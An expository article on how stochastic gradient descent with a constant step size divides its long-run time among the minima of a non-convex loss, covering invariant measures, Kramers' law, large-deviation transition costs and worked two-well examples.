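# How stochastic gradient descent divides its time among the minima of a non-convex loss

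## SGD with a constant step size and the fraction of time spent in each basin

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual method for training machine learning models, including neural networks. It lowers a loss f, which measures how badly a model with parameters x fits its data, by taking many small steps, each based on a noisy estimate of the gradient of f. SGD dates from the 1950s, and much of its early theory concerns step sizes that shrink towards zero, for which the iterates converge. Practitioners often hold the step size constant instead, and then the iterates keep moving. If f has several minima, SGD stays near one for a long time before crossing to another, and over a very long run it spends a definite fraction of its steps near each. These fractions depend on the shape of f and the randomness in the gradient estimates, and SGD does not necessarily spend the most time near the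 minimum with the lowest loss.

### The recursion and the basins

In most applications f is an average over m training examples, f(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(x; ξᵢ), where ℓ(x; ξᵢ) is the loss on example ξᵢ. When m is large, the full gradient costs too much to compute at every step. SGD therefore draws a small random batch of examples, a minibatch, and averages only their gradients:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − η [∇f(xₙ) + Zₙ]

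The step size η multiplies each gradient estimate. The gradient noise Zₙ is the difference between the minibatch gradient and the true one. It averages to zero, and its variance falls in proportion to the batch size if the draws are independent. The same recursion also covers algorithms that add artificial noise on purpose, as Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) point out in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*

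Without noise and with very small steps, SGD follows the gradient flow, the curve that solves dx/dt = −∇f(x). One unit of flow time corresponds to 1/η steps. The flow is stationary at the critical points, where ∇f = 0, which are minima, maxima and saddle points. Critical points can also form connected curves or surfaces, called critical components, and the theory treats each component as one unit.

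The basin of a minimum is the set of starting points from which the flow leads to it. Wang and Rhee (2025), in *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape*, call it the "attraction field" and assume the basins fill the whole space apart from their boundaries. The boundaries are the local maxima on a line, and curves that run into saddle points in the plane. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, show this for a test function with three minima and two saddles, where the curves through the saddles divide the plane into three basins.

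A minimum is sharp if the loss curves steeply around it and flat if it curves little. The usual measure is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f, whose eigenvalues are large at a sharp minimum and small at a flat one. Much of the interest in which minima SGD favors comes from the belief that models at flat minima do better on new data, because a small shift in the loss between training and test changes their performance little. Wang and Rhee list several measures of sharpness, such as the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian, and note that many of them change when the same model is written in other parameters. Flatness describes the loss immediately around the minimum, while width is the distance from the minimum to the edge of its basin. Flat minima often have wide basins, but they need not.

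### Why a constant step size prevents convergence

At a minimum the gradient is zero but the noise is not, so the next step moves the iterate away. In one dimension, near a minimum with curvature k, the displacement y from the minimum obeys yₙ₊₁ = (1 − ηk) yₙ − ηZₙ, where Zₙ is noise of variance σ². Each step shrinks the old displacement and adds new noise. The variance v of y stops changing when v = (1 − ηk)² v + η²σ², which gives v = ησ² / (k(2 − ηk)), or about ησ²/(2k) for small η. The iterates therefore form a cloud around the minimum whose width is proportional to √η for small η, and the cloud is wider around a flat minimum than around a sharp one. Decreasing the step size to zero would shrink the cloud to a point.

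*The long-run behaviour of SGD on nonconvex functions* (Malick, 2026) illustrates this with 25 runs on the Himmelblau function, a standard test function with four minima. The last 20 iterates of the runs gather around the minima without converging.

The one exception is a point where every training example has zero gradient. The noise vanishes there, so an iterate that reaches the point stays. Azizian and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the noise has some variance in every direction at every x. This assumption matters for neural networks large enough to fit all their data exactly.

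The standard guarantee for non-convex losses concerns the average squared gradient. Suppose that the gradient of f changes by at most β per unit of distance, that the noise variance is at most σ², and that η ≤ 1/β. Each step then lowers the expected loss by at least (η/2) E‖∇f(xₙ)‖², less a noise term of βη²σ²/2. Adding up N steps gives

(1/N) Σₙ E‖∇f(xₙ)‖² ≤ 2 (f(x₀) − min f) / (ηN) + βησ²

The right-hand side falls like 1/√N when η is proportional to 1/√N, and levels off at a value proportional to η when η is fixed. Either way, SGD spends most of its time where the gradient is small. But the gradient is zero at every critical point, so a run that stays in a poor minimum satisfies the bound as well as a run that stays in the best one. Further theorems show that SGD avoids saddle points, but they do not rank the minima.

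### Occupation measures and invariant measures

Ranking the minima requires measuring how often SGD visits each one. The occupation measure μₙ assigns to each region U the expected fraction of the first n steps that SGD spends in U. With independently drawn minibatches, SGD is a Markov chain, because each iterate depends only on the previous one and the new minibatch. An invariant measure of this chain is a probability distribution μ that one step leaves unchanged, meaning that if x has distribution μ, then so does x − η(∇f(x) + Z).

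Applying one SGD step to μₙ gives the average over steps 1 to n instead of steps 0 to n − 1. These two averages differ only in their first and last terms, so the probabilities they give to any region differ by at most 1/n. Any limit of the occupation measures is therefore invariant, provided the one-step law varies continuously with the starting point. The long-run share of time spent near a minimum is the probability that the invariant measure gives to a small neighbourhood of it.

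An invariant measure exists if two conditions hold. The first is the continuity just mentioned, known as the weak Feller property, which Iutzeler (2024) uses in the talk *What is the Long-Run Behavior of Stochastic Gradient Descent?* The second is that the loss rises strongly enough at infinity, relative to the noise, to bring distant iterates back, so that no probability escapes to infinity. Azizian and colleagues prove existence under assumptions of this sort.

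An invariant measure is unique only under further assumptions. Any mixture of two invariant measures is also invariant, and those that are not mixtures of other invariant measures are called ergodic. If SGD starts at a typical point of an ergodic measure, the fraction of steps it spends in any region converges to the probability of that region under the measure. If there is only one invariant measure, these fractions do not depend on the starting point. Some papers assume uniqueness, including *Stochastic gradient descent with discontinuity across a manifold* (2026).

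Yu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Constant Step Size SGD in the Non-convex Regime*, prove that SGD has a single invariant measure under certain conditions, and that the expected value of a test function after k steps approaches its long-run value at a rate ρᵏ, with ρ < 1. They require that ⟨x, ∇f(x)⟩ ≥ a‖x‖² − c for some positive constants a and c. This makes the negative gradient point back towards the origin when x is far away, but still allows f to have many minima closer in, as in their example x² + 10 sin x. They also require that the gradient grow at most linearly, that the step size η be small enough, and that part of the noise have a density that is positive everywhere.

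*Shuffling the Data, Stretching the Step-size* (2026) explains the mechanism for a variant of SGD that reshuffles its data. Because the noise has a density, the next iterate from any point of a certain set C is drawn, with probability at least some fixed δ > 0, from a distribution that does not depend on the point. One can therefore couple two runs with different starts so that, whenever both are in C, they land on the same point with probability δ and coincide from then on. The pull from far away keeps bringing the runs back to C. If SGD rarely crosses a barrier, however, δ is tiny and the convergence factor ρ is very close to 1, so any real run may be too short to approach the unique invariant measure.

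Minibatch noise from a finite dataset has no density, because the next iterate can take only finitely many values. Shirokoff and Zaleski (2024), in *Convergence of Markov Chains for Constant Step-size Stochastic Gradient Descent*, show that SGD can then have more than one invariant measure. They study losses that are sums of functions of one variable, including the double well F(x) = (1 − x²)²/4, which they split into two training examples with losses F + λx and F − λx. Each step is a gradient step on F plus a push of size ηλ to the left or right. The steepest slope between either minimum and the barrier is 2/(3√3), about 0.385. If λ exceeds this value, enough pushes in the same direction carry SGD over the barrier, and there is one invariant measure. If λ is smaller, both possible steps move the iterate downhill on part of the slope. SGD then never crosses, each well has its own invariant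 measure, and the fraction of time spent in each well depends entirely on where SGD starts. Reducing η does not change this.

The diffusion approximation, which replaces SGD with a continuous process with Gaussian noise, has a single invariant measure covering both wells in either case. In another example from Shirokoff and Zaleski, the lowest minimum lies between two higher ones. For a range of λ, SGD ends up permanently in one of the two higher wells with probability one, even if it starts in the lowest.

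The gradient flow, which is the limit of SGD as η goes to zero, does not determine the fraction of time SGD spends in each basin. *Convergence of constant step stochastic gradient descent for non-smooth non-convex functions* (2020) uses a recurrence argument to show where the invariant measures of SGD concentrate. As η shrinks, their limits are also invariant under the flow, so they are confined to the places to which the flow keeps returning. For a smooth f, these are the critical points. But every critical point is a fixed point of the flow, so any division of probability among them is invariant under it. Only the noise can single out one division, and it still has this effect in the limit, even though its size goes to zero.

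### Settling, leaving and balancing

A run has three time scales. The settling time is the number of steps SGD takes, starting from a point in a basin, to reach the cloud around the minimum and spread out over it. It is of order 1/η, which is also roughly the number of steps over which the noise averages out. The exit time is the number of steps SGD takes to leave the basin. It grows exponentially in 1/η when large noise values are as rare as under a Gaussian, and only as a power of 1/η when they are much more common. The balancing time is the number of steps until the fraction of time spent in each basin stabilises, which requires many crossings between basins in both directions.

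A basin is metastable when its exit time is much longer than its settling time. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes neural network training as a sequence of escapes from metastable basins, though its illustration uses an idealised physical process rather than minibatch SGD.

Landim (2018), in *Metastable Markov chains*, uses random walks on grids to show why it matters whether a walker takes much longer to leave a region than to spread out over it. In one example, four large cubes of grid points, with N points along each side, form a ring in which neighbours touch at a single corner point. A walker needs about N² units of time to spread out over a cube and about N³ to find a corner. Its entry point therefore has no bearing on which exit it takes, and it is equally likely to move to either neighbouring cube. The sequence of cubes visited is then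 a Markov chain with four states. If line segments joined at one point replace the cubes, the walker needs about N² units of time both to spread out and to reach the end. Where it entered still affects when and where it leaves, so the sequence of segments visited is not a Markov chain.

Berglund (2023), in *Reducing metastable continuous-space Markov chains to Markov chains on a finite set*, proves a precise version for chains in continuous space. The chain repeatedly applies a fixed map with N stable points, perturbed at each step by weak noise. The operator that carries the distribution from one step to the next then has exactly N eigenvalues extremely close to 1, separated by a gap from the rest. One equals 1 and corresponds to the invariant measure. The other N − 1 correspond to imbalances between the wells, which fade very slowly, while all other effects of the starting distribution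 fade fast. A Markov chain with N states reproduces the probability of being near each stable point, with an error that stays exponentially small however long the run. Once the process has settled in a well, its exit time is geometrically distributed, so the chance of leaving at the next step doesn't depend on how long it has been there.

SGD does not quite fit this theorem, because both the noise and the underlying map x − η∇f(x) change with η. Azizian and colleagues carry out the reduction for SGD itself, with one state for each critical component. Malick says the mathematics behind this step takes about 100 pages.

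With two wells, the reduced chain needs only two numbers, the mean exit times T₁ and T₂. Crossings in the two directions alternate, so over a long run SGD visits both wells equally often, and the share of well 1 is T₁/(T₁ + T₂). Suppose T₁ = 10,000 steps and T₂ = 1,000 steps. The shares are then 91% and 9%, and they would be the same if both exit times were a million times longer. Three questions about this system have different answers:

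- **Where is SGD after n steps?** If it starts in well 2, it is there with probability 82% after 200 steps and 9.5% after 5,000. The answer depends on the start and on n.
- **How long does it stay?** A visit to well 2 lasts 1,000 steps on average, whatever the rest of the loss looks like.
- **What share of time does the well get in the end?** For well 2 it is 9%, and this depends on both exit times but not on the start.

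After 5,000 steps the probability of being in well 2 is already close to its long-run value of 9%, but the expected fraction of those steps spent there is about 26%, because the first visit still makes up much of the time there. A single run needs many round trips, averaging 11,000 steps each, before the fraction of its time spent in well 2 comes close to 9%. In simulations by Wang and Rhee on a function with four minima, SGD with light-tailed noise never left the well it was in. A histogram of such a run reflects the starting point, so it cannot be used to estimate the long-run shares.

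### A two-well example

A loss in one variable is enough to compare the effects of different kinds of noise. Suppose the loss f has two minima, A and B, separated by a barrier, and grows without bound in both directions. The step size is η = 0.05.

| | Well A | Well B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the minimum | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Distance from the minimum to the barrier | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Loss at the top of the barrier | 1.1 | 1.1 |
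| Climb from the minimum to the top | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Well A has the lower loss and the higher climb, while well B has the wider basin and the flatter floor. A parabola with its vertex at the minimum that passes through the top of the barrier has curvature 2 × climb / distance², which is 12.5 for A and about 1.7 for B. These figures are rough because a smooth f must curve more than this in some places to level off at the top.

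One unit of flow time takes 20 steps. With the approximate curvatures, each step multiplies the expected distance from the minimum by 1 − 0.05 × 12.5, or about 0.38, in A and by about 0.91 in B, so SGD settles within a few steps in A and a few dozen in B. Gradient steps are stable at a minimum only if the curvature there is below 2/η = 40. By that measure, η = 0.05 is small for B but only moderately small for A, so formulas that hold in the limit of small η are less accurate for A.

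## The cost of leaving a basin under light-tailed noise

The long-run share of time SGD spends in a basin depends on how long it stays there, so we first calculate the exit time, here for light-tailed noise, whose large values are at least as rare as those of a Gaussian. Under such noise, SGD normally leaves a basin through a run of many moderate uphill pushes. The probability of such a run falls exponentially in 1/η, and the coefficient of 1/η in the exponent is called the transition cost. Physicists worked out the same quantity for a particle sliding down a potential under random thermal kicks, and much of the literature on SGD uses their equation.

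### The diffusion that approximates SGD

Suppose the gradient noise has variance σ² in every direction and at every point. One SGD step then moves x by −η∇f(x) on average and adds a random displacement of variance η²σ². Brownian motion W, the continuous limit of a random walk, gains variance in proportion to the time that passes. Since a step lasts η units of flow time, the diffusion

dX = −∇f(X) dt + √η σ dW

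gains variance ησ² × η = η²σ² per step, the same as SGD. For noise with a covariance matrix Σ(x), the square root of Σ(x) replaces σ. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, give the usual argument for the Gaussian form of the random term: a minibatch gradient averages many examples, so by the central limit theorem it is roughly Gaussian when the batch is large.

With constant σ, the diffusion has a stationary density in closed form. Write D = ησ²/2, which physicists call the temperature. In one dimension the gradient carries probability downhill at the rate f′(x)ρ(x), where ρ is the density, and the noise spreads it from dense places to thin ones at the rate Dρ′(x). These two flows cancel everywhere if Dρ′ = −f′ρ, and the solution is

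ρ(x) ∝ exp(−f(x)/D) = exp(−2f(x)/(ησ²)).

The same formula holds in any dimension. The density at a point depends on the loss there and not on the slope or curvature, so flatness increases the time spent near a minimum only by enlarging the region the iterates cover. Halving the step size squares the ratio of the densities at any two points. These results assume that the noise has the same size everywhere. The noise in SGD varies with position, which drastically changes the escape rate, according to *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (2021).

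### Kramers' law

Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews how long the diffusion takes to get from one minimum x* over a barrier with its top at z* to another minimum. The mean time is approximately

C exp([f(z*) − f(x*)]/D).

Van 't Hoff proposed the exponential form for chemical reaction rates, and Arrhenius gave it a physical justification. Eyring in 1935 and Kramers in 1940 added the prefactor C, which in one dimension is

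C = 2π / √(f″(x*) |f″(z*)|).

The one-dimensional case has an exact solution, from which the formula follows. If the diffusion starts at x and has to reach a point a to its left, the mean time is

(1/D) ∫ₐˣ ∫_z^∞ exp([f(z) − f(y)]/D) dy dz.

For small D, almost all of this integral comes from y close to the minimum and z close to the top of the barrier. Replacing f by a parabola near each of these points turns the double integral into a product of two Gaussian integrals, √(2πD/f″(x*)) and √(2πD/|f″(z*)|), times the exponential. Dividing by D gives Kramers' formula, with a relative error of order √D. The two square roots measure the widths of the cloud at the minimum and of the nearly flat region at the top. A flatter minimum lengthens the stay, and so does a flatter top, because the diffusion crosses it slowly.

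In higher dimensions, the diffusion crosses at a saddle point. To find the relevant one, take the highest loss along each path between the two minima and choose the path that makes this maximum lowest. The Eyring–Kramers law then gives

C = (2π/|λ₁|) √(|det ∇²f(z*)| / det ∇²f(x*)),

where λ₁ is the only negative eigenvalue of the Hessian at the saddle. A broad pass, with little curvature across the direction of travel, shortens the mean time. Bovier, Eckhoff, Gayrard and Klein published a full proof only in 2004. The law requires nonzero curvature at both points, and Wang and Zhu derive a different prefactor for wells whose minima form curves or singular sets.

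These times are in units of flow time, so the number of steps is larger by a factor of 1/η. The step size has a much larger effect through D in the exponent. If the exponential factor is a million at some η, it is a trillion at η/2.

### Why the approximation does not cover the long run

Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, proved in what sense the diffusion approximates SGD. Fix a flow time T and a smooth test function g that grows at most polynomially. For every step k up to T/η,

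|E g(xₖ) − E g(X at time kη)| ≤ Cη.

The inequality compares the distributions of the two processes, not their individual paths, so a diffusion with Gaussian noise can approximate SGD with noise of another shape. In the basic version, the proof adds up T/η single-step errors of order η², which gives a total error of order η. Adding the small term −(η/4)∇‖∇f‖² to the drift improves the bound to Cη². The constant C depends on T but not on η. *A Rate Transfer Method* (2026) points out that errors also accumulate as the time horizon grows in approximations that keep the paths themselves close.

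The diffusion approximation can hold at all times if the loss has one basin and enough curvature. *Uniform-in-Time Weak Error Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithms via Diffusion Approximation* (2019) extended the approximation to infinite time. In *On uniform-in-time diffusion approximation for stochastic gradient descent*, Li and Wang (2022) proved that the error stays below Cη² at all times when f is strongly convex, even if the losses on single examples are not. The pull towards the minimum removes old errors as fast as new ones arise. For general losses, Li and Wang obtain the approximation only up to flow times of order log(1/η). With η = 0.05, log(1/η) is about 3, which corresponds to about 60 steps, whereas leaving a basin can take trillions of steps.

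Azizian and colleagues explain why, in general, no T is both long enough for the diffusion to reach its stationary density and short enough for SGD to track it. The diffusion has to cross barriers to reach that density, and its temperature ησ²/2 falls with η, so the time it needs grows exponentially as η shrinks. The bound on the distance between the two processes becomes useless long before then. Such a T does exist for an algorithm that adds Gaussian noise at a fixed temperature while its step size goes to zero, because the time to reach the stationary density then does not depend on the step size.

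The bound also limits only the additive error. The chance of leaving a basin within time T may be 10⁻¹², and an additive error of order η or η² is too large to estimate a probability that small. Li and Wang mention that the bound of order η holds for any smooth positive definite matrix in place of the true noise covariance. Diffusions with σ² = 1 and σ² = 2 therefore both approximate the same SGD to first order over finite times. Yet at η = 0.05, the exponential factor in Kramers' law for a barrier of height 0.7 is e²⁸ for the first and e¹⁴ for the second. For the same reason, the approximation theorem is consistent with the double well of Shirokoff and Zaleski, which the diffusion crosses and SGD does not.

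Several papers calculate exit times for the diffusion itself. *On the diffusion approximation of nonconvex stochastic gradient descent* (2017) and *Exponential escape efficiency of SGD from sharp minima in non-stationary regime* (2021) both obtain times exponential in 1/η. These results apply to SGD only if the diffusion stays accurate over the whole exit time, and Wang and Zhu say this must still be established before their own formula applies to SGD.

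### A direct calculation for SGD

Large deviation theory estimates the probabilities of rare events on a logarithmic scale. Its errors are multiplicative, so the estimate remains informative however small the probability is. Freidlin and Wentzell developed the theory for diffusions with weak noise, and Kifer extended it to discrete-time processes. Both worked on closed, bounded spaces. Azizian and colleagues (2024) adapted it to SGD on an unbounded space with quite general noise, including noise that takes only finitely many values.

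The starting point is the cumulant-generating function of the noise at x,

K(x, p) = log E exp(⟨p, Z⟩),

where p is any vector. In one dimension it expands as σ²p²/2 + κ₃p³/6 + κ₄p⁴/24 and so on. The variance fixes the leading term. The coefficient κ₃ measures asymmetry, and κ₄ measures how much of the variance comes from rare large values. For a Gaussian all terms after the leading one vanish. Azizian and colleagues assume that K(x, p) is at most a constant times ‖p‖², which holds for every bounded noise. Under heavy-tailed noise K is infinite, and the method breaks down.

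Next comes the convex conjugate of K,

K*(x, w) = the largest value over p of ⟨p, w⟩ − K(x, p).

It measures how unlikely it is that many noise values average to w. In one dimension, take m independent draws and any p > 0. Markov's inequality bounds the chance that their average is at least w by

e^(−mpw) E exp(p(Z₁ + … + Z_m)) = exp(−m[pw − K(p)]).

The best choice of p gives the bound exp(−m K*(w)), and Cramér's theorem shows that this bound is tight to leading order in the exponent.

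Over a stretch of steps short enough for x to stay nearly constant, SGD moves with velocity −(∇f(x) + average noise), measured in distance per unit of flow time. To move with velocity v, it needs noise that averages −(v + ∇f(x)). The cost rate for velocity v is therefore

L(x, v) = K*(x, −(v + ∇f(x))),

which Azizian and colleagues call the Lagrangian, after its counterpart in mechanics. It is zero when v = −∇f(x), since following the gradient flow needs no luck, and positive for every other velocity.

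Now take a whole path γ over a flow time T and cut it into short pieces of duration dt. SGD takes dt/η steps in each piece, so it follows that piece with probability about exp(−L dt/η). Multiplying the probabilities of all pieces gives exp(−S/η), where

S[γ] = ∫₀ᵀ L(γ(t), γ′(t)) dt

is the action of the path. The step size does not appear in S itself.

The cutting argument is heuristic, because the noise distribution changes as x moves. Azizian and colleagues prove a precise version for the curve X that joins successive iterates by straight lines. For any fixed T, distance δ and tolerance ε, two bounds hold when η is small enough. The probability that X stays within δ of a given path γ is at least exp(−(S[γ] + ε)/η), and the probability that X strays further than δ from every path of action at most s is no more than exp(−(s − ε)/η). These bounds are the large deviation principle for SGD.

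T is fixed here too, but this time a finite horizon is enough. Berglund sketches why this holds for diffusions. Wherever the process is inside a basin, it soon returns to near the minimum. From there it leaves within time T with a small probability q ≈ exp(−B/η), where B is the least action of any path out of the basin. If it doesn't leave, it starts again from nearly the same position, so leaving takes about 1/q periods of length T on average. An error by a factor e^(ε/η) in q changes the estimated exit time by the same factor, however many periods there are.

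The quasi-potential from a point x to a point x′ is the least action over all paths and durations. The transition cost B_ij is the smallest quasi-potential from a point of critical component i to a point of component j. Azizian and colleagues observe SGD once every 1/η steps, long enough for the noise to average out, and show that after component i it visits component j next with probability of order exp(−B_ij/η). When there are several possible exits, the one with the lowest transition cost is therefore more likely than the others by a factor exponential in 1/η. In Freidlin and Wentzell's theorem, the exit point concentrates at the boundary point with the lowest quasi-potential, if that point is unique.

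Bounded noise causes much of the difficulty in the SGD proof. If the noise never exceeds some size, SGD cannot move against the gradient faster than a certain speed, and L is infinite for all higher speeds. The quasi-potential can then jump where the older theory needs it to be continuous. Azizian and colleagues assume that every B_ij is finite and recover enough regularity near the critical components to continue the proof. *Large Deviations Analysis For Regret Minimizing Stochastic Approximation Algorithms* (2024) obtains escape probabilities of the same exponential kind for a related class of algorithms, also with noise more general than additive Gaussian.

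### Gaussian noise and the reversed path

For Gaussian noise of variance σ² in every direction, K(p) = σ²‖p‖²/2, the conjugate is K*(w) = ‖w‖²/(2σ²), and the action is

S[γ] = (1/(2σ²)) ∫₀ᵀ ‖γ′ + ∇f(γ)‖² dt.

Expanding the squares shows that ‖γ′ + ∇f‖² = ‖γ′ − ∇f‖² + 4⟨γ′, ∇f⟩. The last term is four times the rate at which the loss changes along the path, so its integral depends only on the endpoints:

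S[γ] = (1/(2σ²)) ∫₀ᵀ ‖γ′ − ∇f(γ)‖² dt + (2/σ²) [f(γ(T)) − f(γ(0))].

The integral on the right is never negative, and it vanishes when γ′ = +∇f(γ), which is the gradient flow run backwards. No path that climbs a height h can thus cost less than 2h/σ². The reversed flow line from the top of the barrier to the minimum attains this value in the limit, because the reversed flow leaves the minimum infinitely slowly. A descent costs nothing, since the ordinary flow has zero action. Azizian and colleagues, in their later paper on convergence times, write the cost between two critical points that a flow line connects as

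B_ij = 2 max(f_j − f_i, 0)/σ².

The most likely way out of a basin is therefore the gradient-flow path into it, followed in reverse. On the climb, the noise must average 2∇f in the uphill direction, with half cancelling the gradient and half moving the iterate uphill at the speed of the flow. The probability of the climb depends only on its height. A long, gentle slope needs weak pushes for many steps, while a short, steep slope of the same height needs strong pushes for a few, and the two climbs are equally likely.

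Dividing the cost 2h/σ² by η gives h/D, the exponent in Kramers' law. The diffusion therefore has the correct exponent for constant Gaussian noise, and the large deviation argument proves this exponent for SGD over times much longer than the approximation theorems cover. Azizian and colleagues (2024) show that truncating the Gaussian changes the result arbitrarily little if the truncation radius is large enough relative to the gradient. This makes sense because the most likely climb out of the basin needs noise that averages only twice the slope.

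In the later paper, Azizian and colleagues tested the exponential law on a function with three minima. For each of several step sizes, they ran SGD 500 times with Gaussian noise, starting near the middle minimum, and counted the steps until it reached the lowest one. The logarithm of the time rose linearly with 1/η. A line with the predicted slope explained 97% of the variation, compared with 99% for the best-fitting line.

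### The two-well example with Gaussian noise

In the two-well example, let the noise be Gaussian with σ² = 1. The climb is 1.0 from well A and 0.7 from well B, so the transition costs are 2.0 and 1.4. Dividing by η = 0.05 gives exponents of 40 and 28:

| | Well A | Well B |
|---|---|---|
| Transition cost, 2 × climb/σ² | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Exponent, cost/η | 40 | 28 |
| Exponential factor | e⁴⁰ ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | e²⁸ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹² |
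| Prefactor in steps, if the curvature at the top is 10 | about 11 | about 30 |

The exit times are of order e⁴⁰ steps for A and e²⁸ steps for B. The prefactors come from Kramers' formula, with approximate curvatures of 12.5 at A and 1.7 at B. B's flatness lengthens its exit time by a factor of 2.7 relative to A's, while its lower barrier shortens it by a factor of e¹², or about 163,000. The curvature at the top of the barrier affects both exit times equally, so it cancels in the comparison.

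A rough count of the noisy steps needed to escape confirms the exponents. If each climb has a constant slope, the slope in A is 1.0/0.4 = 2.5. SGD climbs at speed 2.5 and needs 0.16 units of flow time, or 3.2 steps, each with noise of about 5 standard deviations. The exponent is therefore 3.2 × 5²/2 = 40. In B the slope is 0.78, and SGD needs about 23 steps with noise of about 1.6 standard deviations, which gives an exponent of 28.

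The climb out of A takes only three steps at η = 0.05, too few for the averaging on which the theory relies, so e⁴⁰ is not a realistic exit time. A single noise value of 8 standard deviations would carry SGD the full distance of 0.4 from the minimum of A to the top of the barrier in one step. Gaussian noise exceeds that value about once in 1.6 × 10¹⁵ steps, over a hundred times more often than once in e⁴⁰ steps. At η = 0.01 the same jump would need 40 standard deviations, with an exponent of 800, so the gradual climb, with an exponent of 200, is far more likely. The costs 2.0 and 1.4 apply in the limit of small η. For B, where the climb takes 23 steps, that limit is already a fair guide at η = 0.05.

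### Noise with the same variance and a different cost

Minibatch noise is not Gaussian, and a different noise distribution with the same variance can change the cost of a climb by any factor. In one dimension this is easy to calculate. Suppose the noise is symmetric around zero and SGD climbs a slope g at speed v. Moving a unit of distance takes time 1/v and so costs K*(v + g)/v. Let q be the positive solution of

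K(q) = gq.

The definition of the conjugate gives K*(v + g) ≥ q(v + g) − K(q) = qv for every v, with equality at one speed. The least cost per unit of distance is therefore q, and the cost of the climb is the integral of q over the distance. For Gaussian noise, σ²q²/2 = gq, so q = 2g/σ², and integrating over the distance gives 2h/σ² again.

Now let the noise be +s or −s with equal chance. Its variance is s², and K(q) = log cosh(sq). With y = sq, the equation for the cost becomes

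log cosh(y) = (g/s) y.

For Gaussian noise of variance s² the corresponding value is y = 2g/s. The two agree on gentle slopes and separate on steep ones:

| Slope g as a fraction of s | y, noise ±s | y, Gaussian noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 6.93 | 1.80 | 3.9 |
| 0.99 | 69.3 | 1.98 | 35 |
| 1 or more | infinite | 2 or more | infinite |

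At a slope of 0.9s, the cost of climbing per unit of distance is nearly four times the value predicted from the variance. When y is large, log cosh(y) is close to y − log 2, so y ≈ log 2/(1 − g/s). The log 2 is the cost of one step in which the noise must point uphill, which has probability 1/2. On a slope just below s, the noise must point uphill on almost every step, and each step gains very little height. Once the slope reaches s, even an unbroken run of uphill noise makes no progress, so the cost is infinite.

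The double well of Shirokoff and Zaleski has this noise, with s = λ and a greatest slope of 0.385 on the way to the barrier. When λ is large enough for SGD to cross, the integral of q gives the cost of crossing. At λ = 0.55, one of the values they illustrate, the cost is about 2.25, compared with 1.65 for Gaussian noise of the same variance. With η = 0.05, this difference makes the exit time longer than under Gaussian noise by a factor of about e¹², or 170,000. At λ = 2, the slope never exceeds a fifth of λ, and the two costs differ by less than 3%. For λ = 2 and η ≈ 0.07, Shirokoff and Zaleski found crude agreement between the exact invariant measure and the density of the diffusion.

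In the two-well example, noise of ±1 has the same variance as the Gaussian noise used above. The average slope on the way out of A is 2.5, well over 1, so the cost is infinite and SGD never leaves A. The average slope out of B is 0.78, but a smooth climb has to be steeper than its average somewhere. If the slope rises and falls like a parabola, its peak is 1.5 times the average, or 1.17, so SGD never leaves B either. This case violates the assumption that all transition costs are finite.

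Leaving a basin can also be easier than under Gaussian noise. Let the noise be zero in nine steps out of ten and ±√10 in the tenth, which again gives a variance of 1. On a slope of 1, the equation K(q) = q has the solution q ≈ 1.25, compared with 2 for Gaussian noise. At η = 0.05, a climb of height 1 on that slope would have an exponent of about 25 instead of 40. Rare large values make the climb easier because a few in the same direction can carry the iterate far uphill before the gradient pulls it back.

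Matching the variance is therefore not enough to predict an exit time, and the error grows as η shrinks, because 1/η multiplies any error in the cost. The diffusion reproduces only the leading term of K, which is adequate when the lowest-cost climb needs average noise that is small compared with the largest noise values and the remaining cumulants are modest. For SGD with momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (Li, 2026) similarly concludes that the mean and covariance of the gradients at every point can fail to determine the exit behaviour, even with independent minibatches.

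The transition costs above hold only for independent minibatches, but many training programs shuffle the data and go through all of it before repeating an example. Shuffling makes successive noise values dependent, so the probabilities of consecutive pushes can no longer be multiplied. Li constructs two small datasets whose gradients have the same distribution at every x. With independent draws, momentum SGD behaves identically on both. With shuffling, the probability of leaving a certain region within two steps is 1/2 on one dataset and 0 on the other. The datasets differ in which gradients at different points belong to the same example, and this matters under shuffling because once an example has been used, the next gradient has to come from the remaining ones.

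## From transition costs to long-run shares

With two wells, SGD visits both equally often, so the exit times determine the long-run shares. With three or more, the shares also depend on where SGD goes when it leaves a well. In 2024 Azizian and colleagues solved the general case for light-tailed noise. They combine the transition costs B_ij into an energy E_i for each critical component, and prove that the long-run share of component i is about proportional to exp(−E_i/η). This has the same form as the Boltzmann–Gibbs distribution in statistical physics, where a system at temperature T is in a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T). For SGD the step size η takes the place of the temperature, and the energies account for both the loss and the noise.

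### What the theorems assume

| Assumption | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| f(x) → ∞ as ‖x‖ → ∞ | Losses that approach their lowest value only at infinity, such as exp(−x²) |
| The gradient of f changes by at most β per unit of distance | Losses that grow faster than a quadratic |
| The critical points form finitely many components, and smooth paths connect the points within each one | Infinitely many separate minima, and irregular critical sets |
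| The noise averages to zero, and its covariance matrix is positive definite at every x | Points or directions without noise |
| K(x, p) ≤ σ∞²‖p‖²/2 for some constant σ∞ (sub-Gaussian tails) | Heavy-tailed noise |
| Far from the origin, ‖∇f(x)‖²/σ∞² stays above 16 d log 6, where d is the number of parameters | Losses too flat at a distance to bring SGD back, such as log(1 + x²) |
| Every transition cost B_ij is finite | Basins that SGD cannot leave |

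Minibatch noise often fails the covariance condition. With m training examples, the noise is a linear combination of the m deviations ∇ℓ(x; ξᵢ) − ∇f(x). These deviations add up to zero, so they span at most m − 1 dimensions. At every x, a model with at least as many parameters as training examples therefore has directions without noise. The theorems do not cover such models, which include many neural networks, unless the noise also has another source.

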